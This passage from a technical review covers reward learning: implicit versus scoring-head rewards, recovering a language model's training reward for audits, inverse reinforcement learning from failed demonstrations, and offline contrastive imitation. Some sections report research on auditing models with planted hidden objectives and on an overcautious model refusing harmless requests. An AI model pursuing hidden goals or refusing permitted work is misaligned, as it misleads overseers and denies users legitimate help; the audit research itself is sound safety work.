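Their explanation is that implicit rewards depend too much on the exact tokens. Suppose a model is trained to prefer "No" to "Yes", then tested on "Nope" and "Yep". The DPO loss depends on the difference between the log probabilities of "No" and "Yes". The normalising constant cancels in this difference, leaving only the two tokens' logits. If the hidden representations stay fixed, training therefore changes only the output weights for "No" and "Yes". The probabilities of "Nope" and "Yep" change by the same factor, so their implicit rewards are always equal and cannot be used to rank them. A scoring head can still give "Nope" a high reward if its hidden representation resembles that of "No".

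With longer answers, the implicit reward can be less accurate than guessing. Raising the probability of one word lowers that of other words that would fit in the same place, which are often synonyms. Razin and colleagues trained four small models to prefer answers that agree with a statement over answers that disagree. The implicit reward and the scoring head were both perfectly accurate on the original wording. On paraphrases, the scoring head remained perfect, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time, meaning it almost always favoured the answer that disagreed.

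This experiment used only four answers of each kind, so relying on the exact words was unusually easy. In larger tests, Razin and colleagues trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on either general chat or maths. They tested the models on similar data, on data with a different surface form, such as paraphrases and translations, and on other subjects.

| Training data | Test data | Scoring head | Implicit reward |
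|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Different wording or language | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Similar | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Other maths solutions | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Removing the reference model did not close the gap, nor did training the scoring head on the hidden representations of all the tokens in an answer, so neither difference explains it. The scoring head also produced larger margins between the rewards of two answers, which makes later reinforcement learning easier. But implicit rewards trained on chat were about ten percentage points more accurate on maths and code than the scoring head. Razin and colleagues do not explain this reversal, but it shows that sensitivity to tokens is not the only thing that affects accuracy, and that an implicit reward can be the better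 choice for a new subject.

The maths results are a reason for caution about step scores in particular, because accuracy fell from 97% on similar solutions to chance on other maths solutions. Yuan and colleagues' step scores did improve the choice among solutions written by a Mistral model, although all their training solutions came from Llama, so some change of style is evidently harmless. Before relying on a log ratio as a reward, one could reword a sample of good and bad answers and check that the log ratio still ranks them in the same order.

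## Can the contrast show what a language model was trained to value?

Outsiders usually cannot inspect the reward that a company used to train its language model. If they can sample the model's answers from before and after training, they could try to recover the reward from the difference. If the recovered reward favoured flattery, for instance, an auditor would know to expect a whole class of bad answers. Researchers test this idea by training a model on a known reward, recovering a reward from its behaviour and comparing the two.

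### Fitting a separate reward

Reading an implicit reward off the log ratio requires both models' probabilities. An explicit reward is a separate network that scores answers directly, and fitting one requires only sampled answers. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, show the network several answers to the same prompt $x$, one from the trained model and the rest from the base model, and train it to pick out the trained model's answer. If $R$ is the network's score, answer $y_i$ gets the probability

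$$P(i)=\frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{R(x,y_j)}}.$$

This extends the earlier classifier of good and bad recordings to several answers at once. The best possible $R$ is again the log ratio, now plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Given "No, wait" and "Yes, quickly" from the overtaking example, one from each model, the ideal network assigns a probability of about 95% that "No, wait" came from the trained model. A judge would prefer "No, wait" with the same probability.

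With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the explicit and implicit rewards would rank answers to a prompt identically. In practice they differ because the network has to generalise from samples. The network can score a paraphrase by its meaning, as a scoring head does, and an auditor can examine each term in its final weighted sum. But neither kind of reward shows goals that the two models share, such as politeness that the base model already had.

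### Recovering a reward against toxicity

In an early test, *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, using a classifier for toxic (abusive or hateful) text as the reward. The team then looked for a reward that was a weighted sum of the base model's hidden representation. Their algorithm, like Ng and Russell's, repeatedly adds its own outputs to the comparison set and chooses the weights that best separate the good outputs' average features from the rest. In practice, they trained one linear layer on batches of 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic texts, with an extra penalty for scoring a toxic text higher than a non-toxic one. This separates the scores of good and bad texts but, unlike Beigi and colleagues' loss, does not make the size of the gap match the log ratio.

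The paper reports up to 85% accuracy in predicting human preferences. On 500 test sentences with human labels, the reward recovered from the larger model correctly classified 95.2% of the toxic sentences and 74.0% of the others. The reward recovered from the smaller model identified only half of the toxic ones.

For an audit, the recovered reward's agreement with the reward used in training matters more, and for the larger model the two agreed on only 72.0% of sentences. The reported errors imply that the training reward was right about 83% of the time. Two classifiers that are right 85% and 83% of the time and make unrelated mistakes would agree on about 73% of sentences. So the recovered reward captured toxicity in general, but there is no sign that it captured anything specific to this training reward, such as its blind spots.

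The likely reason is that the successful runs seem to have used human-labelled comments as the good and bad examples, not the two models' own outputs. A reward fitted to those comments reflects the labellers' judgement of toxicity, whatever the trained model learned. Training had barely changed the larger model, whose rate of toxic outputs on one set of prompts fell from 23.7% to 22.2%. Joselowitz and colleagues also fitted rewards to data from a training process that had hardly reduced toxicity, and the smaller model's reward classified every sentence as non-toxic. An auditor who didn't know the training goal could not tell whether the training had been weak or the recovery of the reward had failed.

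Several rewards also fitted the data about equally well. The researchers saved 60 versions of the smaller model's reward during fitting and compared eight that classified sentences with similar success. Some mainly gave toxic sentences large penalties, while others mainly gave harmless sentences large bonuses. Part of this variation is only a difference in offset or scale, which doesn't matter. Joselowitz and colleagues see the variety as a strength because users can pick the reward that suits their task. That makes sense for someone training a new model, but an auditor wants to know which reward was used to train the existing one.

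In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) kept a probability distribution over the weights instead of choosing one reward. They updated the distribution in five rounds, using pairs of short outputs from the trained and base models. A model trained on the average reward after the first round avoided toxic words by producing incoherent, broken-off text. Training on rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward, so reducing the ambiguity made the inferred reward more useful for training.

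The narrowing of the distribution is weaker evidence, because more data makes such a model more certain even when its assumptions are wrong. Bou and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.989 between the reward's uncertainty and a text's distance from the training data. This correlation is nearly automatic for a weighted sum of features, since uncertainty about the weights matters more when the features are large. On helpfulness, which is harder to define than toxicity, the recovered reward picked the trained model's answer in about 73% of pairs. Using a model with 8 billion parameters instead of 1 billion improved this by less than half a percentage point.

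### Concentrating on the difficult pairs

Most pairs are easy, and many rewards order them correctly. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) therefore give extra weight to the pairs that the current reward gets wrong or scores almost equally. They call these pairs failures and the method Failure-Aware inverse reinforcement learning. The failures are mistakes by the reward being fitted, not a demonstrator's failed attempts.

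Let $\Delta$ be the reward of the trained model's output minus that of the base model's output. A pair counts as a failure if $\Delta$ is below a threshold. If labels such as "toxic" are available, a pair also counts when the reward has the wrong sign for either output. The reward is the sum of a main part, fitted to all pairs, and a correction with weights $w_F$, fitted to the failures. Training minimises

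$$L=L_{\text{all}}+\lambda L_{\text{failures}}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w_F\|^2,$$

where the last term keeps the correction small. In one version, a pair's loss is $\max(0,M-\Delta)$, with a larger required margin $M$ for failures. The other is based on maximum entropy and uses $\log(1+e^{-\Delta/\tau})$, with a lower temperature $\tau$ or a larger weight for failures. For example, with $M=0.8$, outputs scored 2.0 and 1.9 have a loss of 0.7. If failures must reach a margin of 1.6 and $\lambda=10$, the same pair adds another 15, while a pair scored 4 and 1 adds nothing. The weight $\lambda$ starts at 10 and shrinks during training.

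Patel and colleagues collected 20,000 pairs of outputs for each of several small models trained against toxicity. With failures chosen by the threshold alone, the maximum-entropy version's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.760 to 0.802. On 10,000 human-written comments, accuracy rose from 77.0% to 82.5%. Retraining a base model on the new reward left about 6% of its outputs toxic, compared with 9% for the standard method and 4% for the true reward.

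The failure-aware version nevertheless recovered a reward further from the one used in training than the standard maximum-entropy method did. On a distance that ignores scale and offset, where zero is a perfect match, the failure-aware version scored 0.822 and the standard method 0.709. These figures come from the paper's results table and contradict its text, which claims an improvement. The distance fell to 0.628 when ground-truth toxicity labels identified the failures, but an auditor can only supply such labels after guessing that the goal concerns toxicity.

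Some failures may not be errors in the reward. In the overtaking example, the trained model answers "Yes, quickly" 10% of the time and the base model answers "No, wait" 10% of the time, so one pair in a hundred has the worse answer marked as preferred. A correct reward fails on this pair, and the extra weight then makes the reward less accurate. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold can misclassify ambiguity as error.

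They also prove that the stricter margin shrinks the feasible reward set, the set of all rewards consistent with the data. However, doubling a reward doubles all its margins, so any reward that met the old margin meets the new one after scaling up. Unless something else limits the reward's size, the stricter margin removes only smaller-scale copies of rewards that remain in the set, and the same rankings are possible as before.

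### Taking the reward apart

Beigi and colleagues report the closest match between recovered and known rewards. They trained Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters on five reward models, and the rank correlation between recovered and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89. They then trained new models on the recovered rewards. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the new models' answers to those of the original trained models 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference in quality. DPO, trained with the same outputs serving as preferred and rejected answers, reproduced the trained model slightly better, but it does not produce a separate reward that can be examined.

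To see what a recovered reward depends on, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden representation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The reward is a weighted sum of the hidden representation's entries, so each feature raises or lowers the reward by a definite amount. In a model biased towards long answers, they found 22 suspicious features, related to verbosity, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padding. In an overcautious model, further training with a penalty on suspicious features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%.

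The method finds suspicious features by looking for those that contribute an unusually large amount to the reward on examples of the bad behaviour, so it needs roughly 100 to 500 such examples. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the method's use against problems nobody has anticipated.

### Looking for the reward inside the model

In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2023), Marks, Abdullah and colleagues searched a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, instead of its outputs. They trained three models with 70 to 160 million parameters to write positive text, using a reward based on a list of words that people had rated from −4 to +4. They then took sentences that differed in one word, such as "That movie was" followed by "great", "okay" or "awful", and measured how far the activations for the good or bad word were from those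 for the neutral one. They trained a simple regression, called a probe, to predict this distance, with a minus sign for bad words, and compared its predictions with the ratings used for the reward.

The probes' scores matched the word ratings poorly. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.02 and 0.09. For one model, the probe gave "precious" a score of −0.81, though its rating was 2.7. The probes did get the sign right for 76% to 92% of words. Correct signs alone put most good words above most bad ones, which should produce a higher tau, so the two tests may have used different words.

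In models trained with DPO to be either helpful and harmless or toxic, probes that only had to classify text as good or bad were at least 99.8% accurate. But a language model can probably distinguish toxic from harmless text before any such training, and Marks and colleagues do not report results for the same probes on the original models. Better evidence comes from switching off features that GPT-4 had judged relevant to the training goal. This lowered the average reward from 1.95 to 1.69 in one model and from 2.07 to 1.96 in another, but had no effect in the third. In a separate analysis of such features, the researchers concluded that they could not show that the model had properly internalised its training reward.

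### A reward with eight readable features

An alternative method uses only features that people can already read. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) describes PARED, which scores an answer using eight features that cover its helpfulness, harmlessness, length and mix of topics. Another language model rates helpfulness and harmlessness. A logistic classifier learns to separate demonstrations from the model's own samples using the features, their squares and their pairwise products, with 44 coefficients in total. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability that an answer is a demonstration. Although the title refers to humans, the demonstrations came from GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

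Wiliński and colleagues fitted separate rewards for answers to adults and to children. They then used the reward to score 16 answers and compared the top-scoring answer with one picked at random from the other 15. A judge model rated the top-scoring answer better in 58.2% of comparisons, excluding ties. The gain was clear for children (62.7%) but not for adults (54.1%, which is within the margin of error of 50%).

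Training on the reward had a larger effect. The table gives win rates for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model against its original version, using 4,000 demonstrations.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PARED only | 72.1% |
| Imitation only | 79.0% |
| Imitation, then DPO | 82.0% |
| Imitation, then helpfulness and harmlessness scores as reward | 73.8% |
| Imitation, then PARED | 85.8% |
| Imitation, then PARED with a frozen reward | 58.1% |

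The demonstrations therefore contained useful information that imitation had not captured. The advantage over using the two scores directly did not hold for a Gemma model, where PARED after imitation reached 61.8% and using the scores directly reached 75.9%.

The frozen reward shows why readable coefficients are useful. Its length coefficients were positive, and the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens during training. By the end, the classifier rated the model's answers as more like demonstrations than the real demonstrations. Refitting the classifier to the model's recent answers kept the average length near 648 tokens. But as in GAIL, refitting leaves less and less of the demonstrators' goals in the reward. An auditor would therefore learn more from the first fit, but even that covers only the eight chosen features, so a preference for flattery would show up only if it affected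 one of them.

### From known goals to unknown ones

Comparing a recovered reward with the training reward assumes that the model learned what its trainers rewarded. But if engineers reward correct answers, the model may instead learn to sound confident, because confident answers in training were usually correct. A successful audit should then find a reward for confidence, which would match the training reward poorly. Retraining a model on the recovered reward, as Beigi and colleagues did, avoids this problem because it compares behaviour rather than rewards. It still misses any differences that the chosen prompts don't bring out.

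Choosing prompts is easy when the goal is known. Patel and colleagues used only fairly toxic prompts, so that the difference between the models would be large. An auditor looking for an unknown goal doesn't know which prompts will reveal it. If a behaviour appears on one prompt in 10,000, a random sample of 20,000 prompts will contain about two examples, too few to affect the fitted reward noticeably.

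Research on hidden goals has a similar limitation. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers planted three objectives in language models and looked for internal features that a panel of reference models lacked. When they suppressed the features they found, the planted behaviour disappeared completely. But they had designed each objective to be absent from the reference models and to appear on a known set of audit prompts.

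These researchers have also tried to recover a known training reward only from models with up to 8 billion parameters, and Patel and colleagues name models above 70 billion as a next step. In a more demanding test, one team would train a large model, and another would have to choose the prompts and features without knowing what the training reward was about.

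## What do failed demonstrations add to successful ones?

A log ratio leaves out whatever good and bad behaviour have in common, which is a serious loss when the bad behaviour is a failed attempt at the same task. Someone who drives well for twenty minutes and then hits a bollard in the car park has done nearly everything a successful driver does. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016) keep the shared part by having the learner imitate the successes in full and using the failures only to add a push away from the failed behaviour.

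Inverse reinforcement learning from failure (IRLF) needs successful demonstrations worth imitating, recordings labelled as failures, a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, and the transition probabilities. Failures are often easy to collect, because people who learn by trial and error produce them anyway, and even a non-expert can demonstrate many informative crashes in a driving simulator.

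### Two formulations that fail and one that works

Labelling a demonstration a failure doesn't specify what went wrong. A failed drive may have been bad throughout, or fine except for one feature, such as the distance to the car in front. A usable method has to handle both cases.

Let $\mu^S_k$ be the average total of feature $k$ in the successful recordings and $\mu^F_k$ the average in the failed ones. The expected totals under the learner's policy $\pi$ depend on where trips begin, so let $m^S_k(\pi)$ be the expected total of feature $k$ from the successes' starting states and $m^F_k(\pi)$ the expected total from the failures' starting states. The maximum-entropy method chooses the policy with the highest entropy $H(\pi)$ among those with $m^S_k(\pi)=\mu^S_k$ for every feature.

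Failures are difficult to include by simply adding the constraint $|m^F_k(\pi)-\mu^F_k|>\alpha_k$ and making the gaps $\alpha_k$ as large as possible. The absolute value splits the allowed policies into separate groups. If failed drivers tailgate for 5 minutes and the gap is 2, the learner may tailgate for less than 3 minutes or more than 7. The constraint is therefore not linear, and Shiarlis and colleagues found that attempts to make it linear quickly became complicated.

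They also considered adding $\sum_k\theta_k\,(m^F_k(\pi)-\mu^F_k)$ to the entropy and maximising over both $\theta$ and $\pi$. This takes a lot of computation, because the two must be solved for together and the learner's totals recomputed every time the policy changes. $\theta$ is also unbounded, and doubling it doubles the bonus.

The version that works gives the difference a name, $z_k=m^F_k(\pi)-\mu^F_k$, and charges for large $\theta$. Subject to matching the successes, it maximises

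$$H(\pi)+\sum_k\theta_k z_k-\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k\theta_k^2.$$

For any given $z$, the best choice is $\theta_k=z_k/\lambda$. Putting this back turns the last two terms into $\frac{1}{2\lambda}\sum_k z_k^2$, the squared distance from the failures, which counts for more when $\lambda$ is small. Raising the learner's total of feature $k$ slightly changes this term at the rate $z_k/\lambda$, so the term acts like a reward with that weight on the feature. The requirement to match the successes contributes a second set of weights, $w^S_k$. The learned reward is therefore

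$$r(s,a)=\sum_k\big(w^S_k+w^F_k\big)\,\phi_k(s,a),\qquad w^F_k=\frac{m^F_k(\pi)-\mu^F_k}{\lambda},$$

where $\phi_k(s,a)$ is the value of feature $k$ for one state and action.

The algorithm starts with $w^F=0$ and random $w^S$, and repeats these steps:

1. Add the two sets of weights to get a reward, and compute the maximum-entropy policy for it.
2. Compute this policy's feature totals from both sets of starting states.
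3. Move $w^S_k$ a small step, by $-\eta\,(m^S_k(\pi)-\mu^S_k)$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
4. Recalculate $w^F_k$ from the formula above.
5. Multiply $\lambda$ by a factor below 1, unless it has reached a preset minimum.

The last step, annealing, is meant to prevent the learner from oscillating, which can happen because $w^S$ changes gradually while $w^F$ jumps to its new value. $\lambda$ starts large, so the failures have almost no effect at first, and their influence grows as $\lambda$ shrinks.

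Annealing probably also helps because the learner can move away from failures in the wrong direction. If failed drivers tailgate for 5 minutes and the learner currently tailgates for 6, then $w^F$ is positive and rewards tailgating. The successes first have to bring the learner below 5 minutes. An earlier method by Grollman and Billard relied on people to identify the right direction. According to *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), someone had to sort the failures into those that overshot the goal and those that fell short.

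### When a failure is only partly wrong

Suppose successful drivers average 8 minutes on the motorway and 1 minute of tailgating, while failed drivers average 8 and 5. The learner currently averages 6 and 3. With $\eta=0.1$, $\lambda=10$ (held fixed for simplicity) and $w^S$ starting at zero, the first two rounds might go as follows.

| Round | Feature | Learner's minutes | $w^S$ | $w^F$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
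| 1 | Motorway | 6 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 1 | Tailgating | 3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| 2 | Motorway | 6 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | Tailgating | 2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.6 |

The two weights on motorway driving cancel at first, so the feature seems to drop out of the reward, as it does in a log ratio. But $w^S$ accumulates from round to round, while $w^F$ depends only on the current gap between the learner and the failures. As the learner approaches 8 minutes on the motorway, $w^F$ shrinks to zero for that feature and approaches $(1-5)/10=-0.4$ for tailgating.

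The example also shows a limit of the method. If both sets of recordings start from the same states and use the same features, then $m^F_k(\pi)$ equals $m^S_k(\pi)$, and every policy that exactly matches the successes is the same distance from the failures. The extra term is then a constant, so the best policy is the one the ordinary method would eventually find. The failures can only speed up learning, or alter the result if the match is inexact. They can change the final answer when they start from different states, or when the designer describes them with different features, which IRLF allows.

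### Demonstrators who meant to fail

Shiarlis and colleagues first tested IRLF on a simulated robot that moves across a grid towards a target while an obstacle moves around. They wrote one reward for the successful demonstrator and another for the failing one, and scored each learner under both from new starting positions. A good learner has a high return under the successful demonstrator's reward and a low return under the failing one's. They compared IRLF with the maximum-entropy method trained on successes alone, using 20 runs of 60 rounds and demonstrations from five starting states.

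| Failures | Successful demonstrator's goal | Failing demonstrator's goal | IRLF's return under the success reward | IRLF's return under the failure reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasting | Reach target, avoid obstacle | Hit obstacle | Higher | About the same |
| Overlapping | Reach target, avoid obstacle | Hit obstacle, reach target | Higher | Higher, since reaching the target counts |
| Complementary | Reach target | Hit obstacle | Higher | Lower |

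The overlapping case matters most for partial failures, and in it IRLF still learned to head for the target. In the complementary case, IRLF did better under the failure reward than even the successful demonstrators, who had no reason to avoid the obstacle. This suggests that it did not match the successful demonstrations exactly. The successful and failed demonstrations seem to have shared their starting states, so the gains in this test probably come from faster learning and inexact matching.

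With the obstacle fixed in one cell, the ordinary method learned a flat reward around it because successful robots keep away. IRLF gave the obstacle and its surroundings a low reward. In the contrasting case, IRLF still did better than the ordinary method when the researchers increased the number of starting states for successful demonstrations from 5 to as many as 2,000 and kept the failures at 5.

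The Factory task, with 512 states and 10 actions, involves cleaning, painting and joining two parts. The successful worker's reward function gave its largest weight, 0.4, to joined parts. The failing worker's gave joined parts a weight of −2 but gave positive weight to cleaning and painting the first part, so the failed demonstrations were partly right here too. Over 15 runs, IRLF's return was very close to the successful worker's and again higher than the return from learning from successes alone.

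For a more realistic test, Shiarlis and colleagues recorded 47 demonstrations of an expert steering a telepresence robot towards one person while politely avoiding another. For safety, they collected 59 failed demonstrations in a simulator, where they deliberately made the robot run into people, follow them or stand next to them. The model had 837,808 states and 1,401 features. Because the true reward was unknown, they ran the ordinary method on each set of recordings, treated the two learned rewards as the true ones, and generated new demonstrations from them. Over six runs, IRLF did substantially better than the ordinary method under the "true" success reward and about the same under the failure reward.

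This shows that IRLF works at a realistic scale when its assumptions hold. They held here by construction, because the artificial demonstrators followed the maximum-entropy model with a reward linear in the same features. Humans may not behave this way. Any mistake the ordinary method made about real politeness also became part of the ground truth. The researchers left using the learned policy to drive the robot for future work.

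### Which failures are worth collecting?

All the failing demonstrators in these tests pursued a bad goal, whereas most people who fail are trying to succeed. In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) compared staged failures with genuine ones on a real robot arm. They adapted Robometer, a model that estimates a robot's progress from video, separately with each of four kinds of failure. An operator guided the arm through staged failures, a person acted out failures by hand on video, and a program generated failures in simulation. The fourth kind was genuine failures, which came from letting an existing robot policy attempt the tasks.

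They then improved the policy on three tasks, using each adapted reward and a human's judgment of whether each attempt had succeeded. Average success was 40% with the original reward and between 60% and 73.3% with the adapted ones, with staged robot failures giving the highest average. Each average covers only 60 trials, so the order of the four sources may be partly due to chance. On cup stacking, training with the original reward cut success from 45% to 5%. That reward estimated the task as half done before the robot had moved any cups, because some were already stacked.

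More failures did not always help. Ten genuine attempts per task improved Robometer's judgement about as much as five staged failures, but with twenty, it judged worse than it did without adaptation. Training also ran longer with more data, so Thiruvenkadam and colleagues could not tell whether the extra data or the longer training caused the decline. Their human and automatic labels gave each attempt partial credit in steps of 0.2, which distinguishes a near miss from a hopeless attempt but gives only one number for the whole attempt.

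### Blaming the end of the trip

IRLF also evaluates each trip as a whole. It can learn to penalise tailgating, but it treats tailgating just before a crash the same as tailgating an hour earlier. *TW-CRL* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses timing to help locate the failure. It defines a trap state as one from which the agent can no longer reach the goal, such as when a robot has pushed an object off the table. The method, Time-Weighted Contrastive Reward Learning, assumes that every failed demonstration ends in a trap state but does not start in one.

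If an agent falls into the trap with probability $k$ at each step, the probability that it is already trapped at step $t$ of a failure lasting $T$ steps is

$$\frac{1-(1-k)^t}{1-(1-k)^T}.$$

With $k=0.1$ and $T=10$, this is 0.15 after one step and 0.63 after five. The researchers then let $k$ grow over time and drop the denominator, which is close to 1 for long trips, to get the weight

$$w(t)=1-\big(1-f(t)\big)^t,\qquad f(t)=\frac{e^{\alpha t}-1}{e^{\alpha T}-1}.$$

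This is a rule of thumb rather than a true probability, because it applies the current value of $k$ to all the earlier steps, even though $k$ was lower then. Each state in a success gets the label $w(t)$, each state in a failure gets $-w(t)$, and a network learns to predict these labels. If successes and failures pass through a state equally often and at the same stage, its labels average to zero.

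The setting $\alpha$ determines how far back the credit and blame reach. For the mazes in the experiments, the paper lists $\alpha=2$ and $T=300$. The formula then gives a weight of 0.52 three steps before the end and 0.01 five steps before, so the labels mark little more than where a trip ended. A driver who passes the last petrol station and later runs out would be blamed only where the car stops. But TW-CRL then trains an agent by trial and error, so the agent can learn which earlier decisions lead to the penalised places. A learner that has only recordings can't experiment in this way and would need labels that place the blame more precisely.

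TW-CRL starts with successful demonstrations, collects failures from the agent's own attempts, and refits the reward as it goes. On two mazes with hidden traps, it averaged returns of 253 and 201, while the best of six other methods scored 196 and 114. One of the six, SASR, also learned from failures. In the first maze, TW-CRL's agent found a shortcut that none of the 35 demonstrations had used, through a gap in a wall. GAIL, AIRL and the maximum-entropy method gave high rewards only to places along the demonstrated route.

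TW-CRL learned more slowly and ended with slightly lower performance when Li and colleagues trained it on only successes or only failures, or replaced its time weights with a constant +1 and −1. They did not compare it with IRLF. In tasks with no clear success or failure, they sorted trips by total return under the environment's own reward, which inverse reinforcement learning is supposed to do without. They also warn that the method suits navigation better than repetitive movements such as running, and that each task needs its own tuning.

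### Blaming a single decision

Research on language-model agents offers a stricter definition of where a failure lies. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest one where replacing the action with the ideal one, then continuing from there, would turn the failure into a success. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) objects that annotators usually don't know the ideal action and can't rerun the trajectory. The definition also misses combined errors. If a driver forgets to refuel and takes the wrong exit, the trip may still fail if only one mistake is corrected, in which case no step counts as decisive.

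Islam's (2026) dissertation, *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, describes a method called CHALIDE, which groups behaviour into strategies and uses them to look for the point where a failed trajectory departs from good practice. The learner is trained to avoid the recorded behaviour around that point, but it can still learn from sound decisions elsewhere in the trajectory. The dissertation's experiments test a related method, CCHAL, which gives every decision a weight instead of searching for one turning point.

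CCHAL weights each decision by the product of two numbers. The first is the decision's share of the credit for the trajectory's outcome. A statistical model assigns this credit so that similar decisions in similar states receive similar amounts. The second, called criticality, measures how differently successful and failed demonstrators act in that situation. For each recorded moment, the method finds the 15 most similar moments among the successes and the 15 most similar among the failures, and compares the actions taken. Suppose the only choice is whether to treat a patient, and doctors treated 12 of the 15 patients who recovered but 3 of the 15 who deteriorated. The criticality is then about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, before rescaling. If they treated 12 in both groups, it is 0. CCHAL then fits a reward with the Bradley-Terry model, treating every success as preferred to every failure.

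Islam tested how well CCHAL predicts recorded decisions in three hospital datasets on septic shock and one dataset from a tutoring system. The table gives Jaccard scores, which measure the overlap between predicted and actual decisions. THEMES, an earlier method, weights all decisions in a trajectory equally.

| Data | THEMES | CCHAL | Without failures in the reward | Without criticality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
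| Mayo Clinic | 0.744 | 0.794 | 0.540 | 0.545 |
| Christiana Care | 0.517 | 0.605 | 0.468 | 0.468 |
| MIMIC-III | 0.883 | 0.890 | 0.776 | 0.769 |
| Tutoring | 0.617 | 0.633 | 0.623 | 0.633 |

The failures seem to matter a great deal in the hospital data, but the pattern is odd. Removing either component, or the credit shares, gives almost the same score, and on all three hospital sets that score is lower than the one for THEMES, which has none of them. On the Mayo data, the same removals lower AUC by only about 0.02. AUC does not depend on the choice of prediction threshold, so part of the large drop in Jaccard may come from that choice. The test also measures agreement with doctors, not patients' health. In one case CCHAL recommended treatment seven hours before the doctors began it, and the records cannot show whether earlier treatment would have helped.

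Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that locating faults improves a reward. In *RoboFailAtlas*, they labelled the faults directly. They collected 124,354 simulated robot trajectories, more than two thirds of them failures, and annotated 29,500 with what went wrong and when, using 36 types of fault such as a slipping grip. They then trained a reward model to predict progress, success and faults. The reward for each stretch of movement was the gain in predicted progress, plus a bonus for predicted success at the end, minus penalties for predicted faults.

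Policies trained on this reward succeeded 50.6% of the time across five tasks. Without the fault labels and penalties, they succeeded about 40% of the time, slightly less often than policies rewarded only on the simulator's final verdict. The model that also learned faults was a little worse at estimating progress, so the gain evidently came from the penalties. An AI model drafted the annotations, and its drafts agreed with a human reference 82.2% of the time, compared with 92.5% agreement between two people. The penalties cover only the listed types of fault, so a robot could still fail in ways the list omits.

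## How can good, bad and unlabelled recordings be combined?

Annotating faults takes a lot of work, and most recordings have no labels. A company with a fleet of cars might have a few trips that an instructor praised, a few that led to complaints, and thousands that nobody has watched. It may also be unwilling to let a half-trained car practise on public roads. The learner must then learn offline, from the recordings alone, without the transition probabilities that IRLF needs or the experiments that TW-CRL's agent runs.

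In *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025) designed a method called ContraDICE for this situation. It needs a small set of expert recordings, a small set of bad ones, and a large unlabelled set that may contain both. *DualCOIL*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, describes the same objective and main theorem under a new name. Its abstract differs from the earlier paper's mainly in mentioning the unlabelled set.

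### Moving towards good behaviour and away from bad

Let $d^G$ and $d^B$ be the occupancy measures of the good and bad demonstrators. ContraDICE looks for a policy whose own occupancy measure $d$ minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}(d\,\|\,d^G)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(d\,\|\,d^B),$$

where $\alpha$ is no longer a temperature but the weight on avoiding bad behaviour. The first term pulls the learner towards the good demonstrators, and the second pushes it away from the bad ones.

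Subtracting a divergence is risky, because the difference between two convex functions can have many local minima. This one doesn't if $\alpha\le 1$. Writing out the logarithms gives

$$(1-\alpha)\sum_{s,a} d\log d\;-\;\sum_{s,a} d\,\log\frac{d^G}{(d^B)^{\alpha}}.$$

The first sum is convex because $x\log x$ is convex and $1-\alpha$ is not negative, and the second sum is linear in $d$. The proof relies on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, whose nonlinear part, $d\log d$, is the same whichever distribution $d$ is compared with. With other divergences, the nonlinear part can depend on that distribution, and Hoang and colleagues point out that convexity may then fail even for small $\alpha$.

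If the learner could choose any occupancy measure it liked, the best one for $\alpha<1$ would be

$$d^*\;\propto\; d^B\left(\frac{d^G}{d^B}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

At $\alpha=0$ this equals $d^G$, so the learner imitates the good demonstrators. Setting $\alpha=0.5$ squares the ratio, which has the same effect as doubling the relative reward in the earlier three-route example. Here is a new set of shares for three routes.

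| Route | Good drivers | Bad drivers | Learner, $\alpha=0.5$ | Learner, $\alpha=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.37 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.996 |

For $\alpha=0.5$, the learner's probabilities of taking the three routes are proportional to $0.5^2/0.6\approx 0.42$, $0.3^2/0.3=0.3$ and $0.2^2/0.1=0.4$. Route 3 gains because good drivers take it twice as often as bad drivers do. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the learner's probability of taking either of the other two routes approaches 0, even though 80% of good drivers take one of them.

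The formula is also very sensitive to rare behaviour. Suppose 1% of good drivers and only 0.01% of bad drivers take a fourth route. Its weight is $0.01^2/0.0001=1$, more than twice that of any other route, so at $\alpha=0.5$ the learner would take it nearly half the time. A handful of bad trips will miss many ordinary roads, and a road isn't good just because it is absent from them. In practice the estimated ratios are smoother, which reduces the problem.

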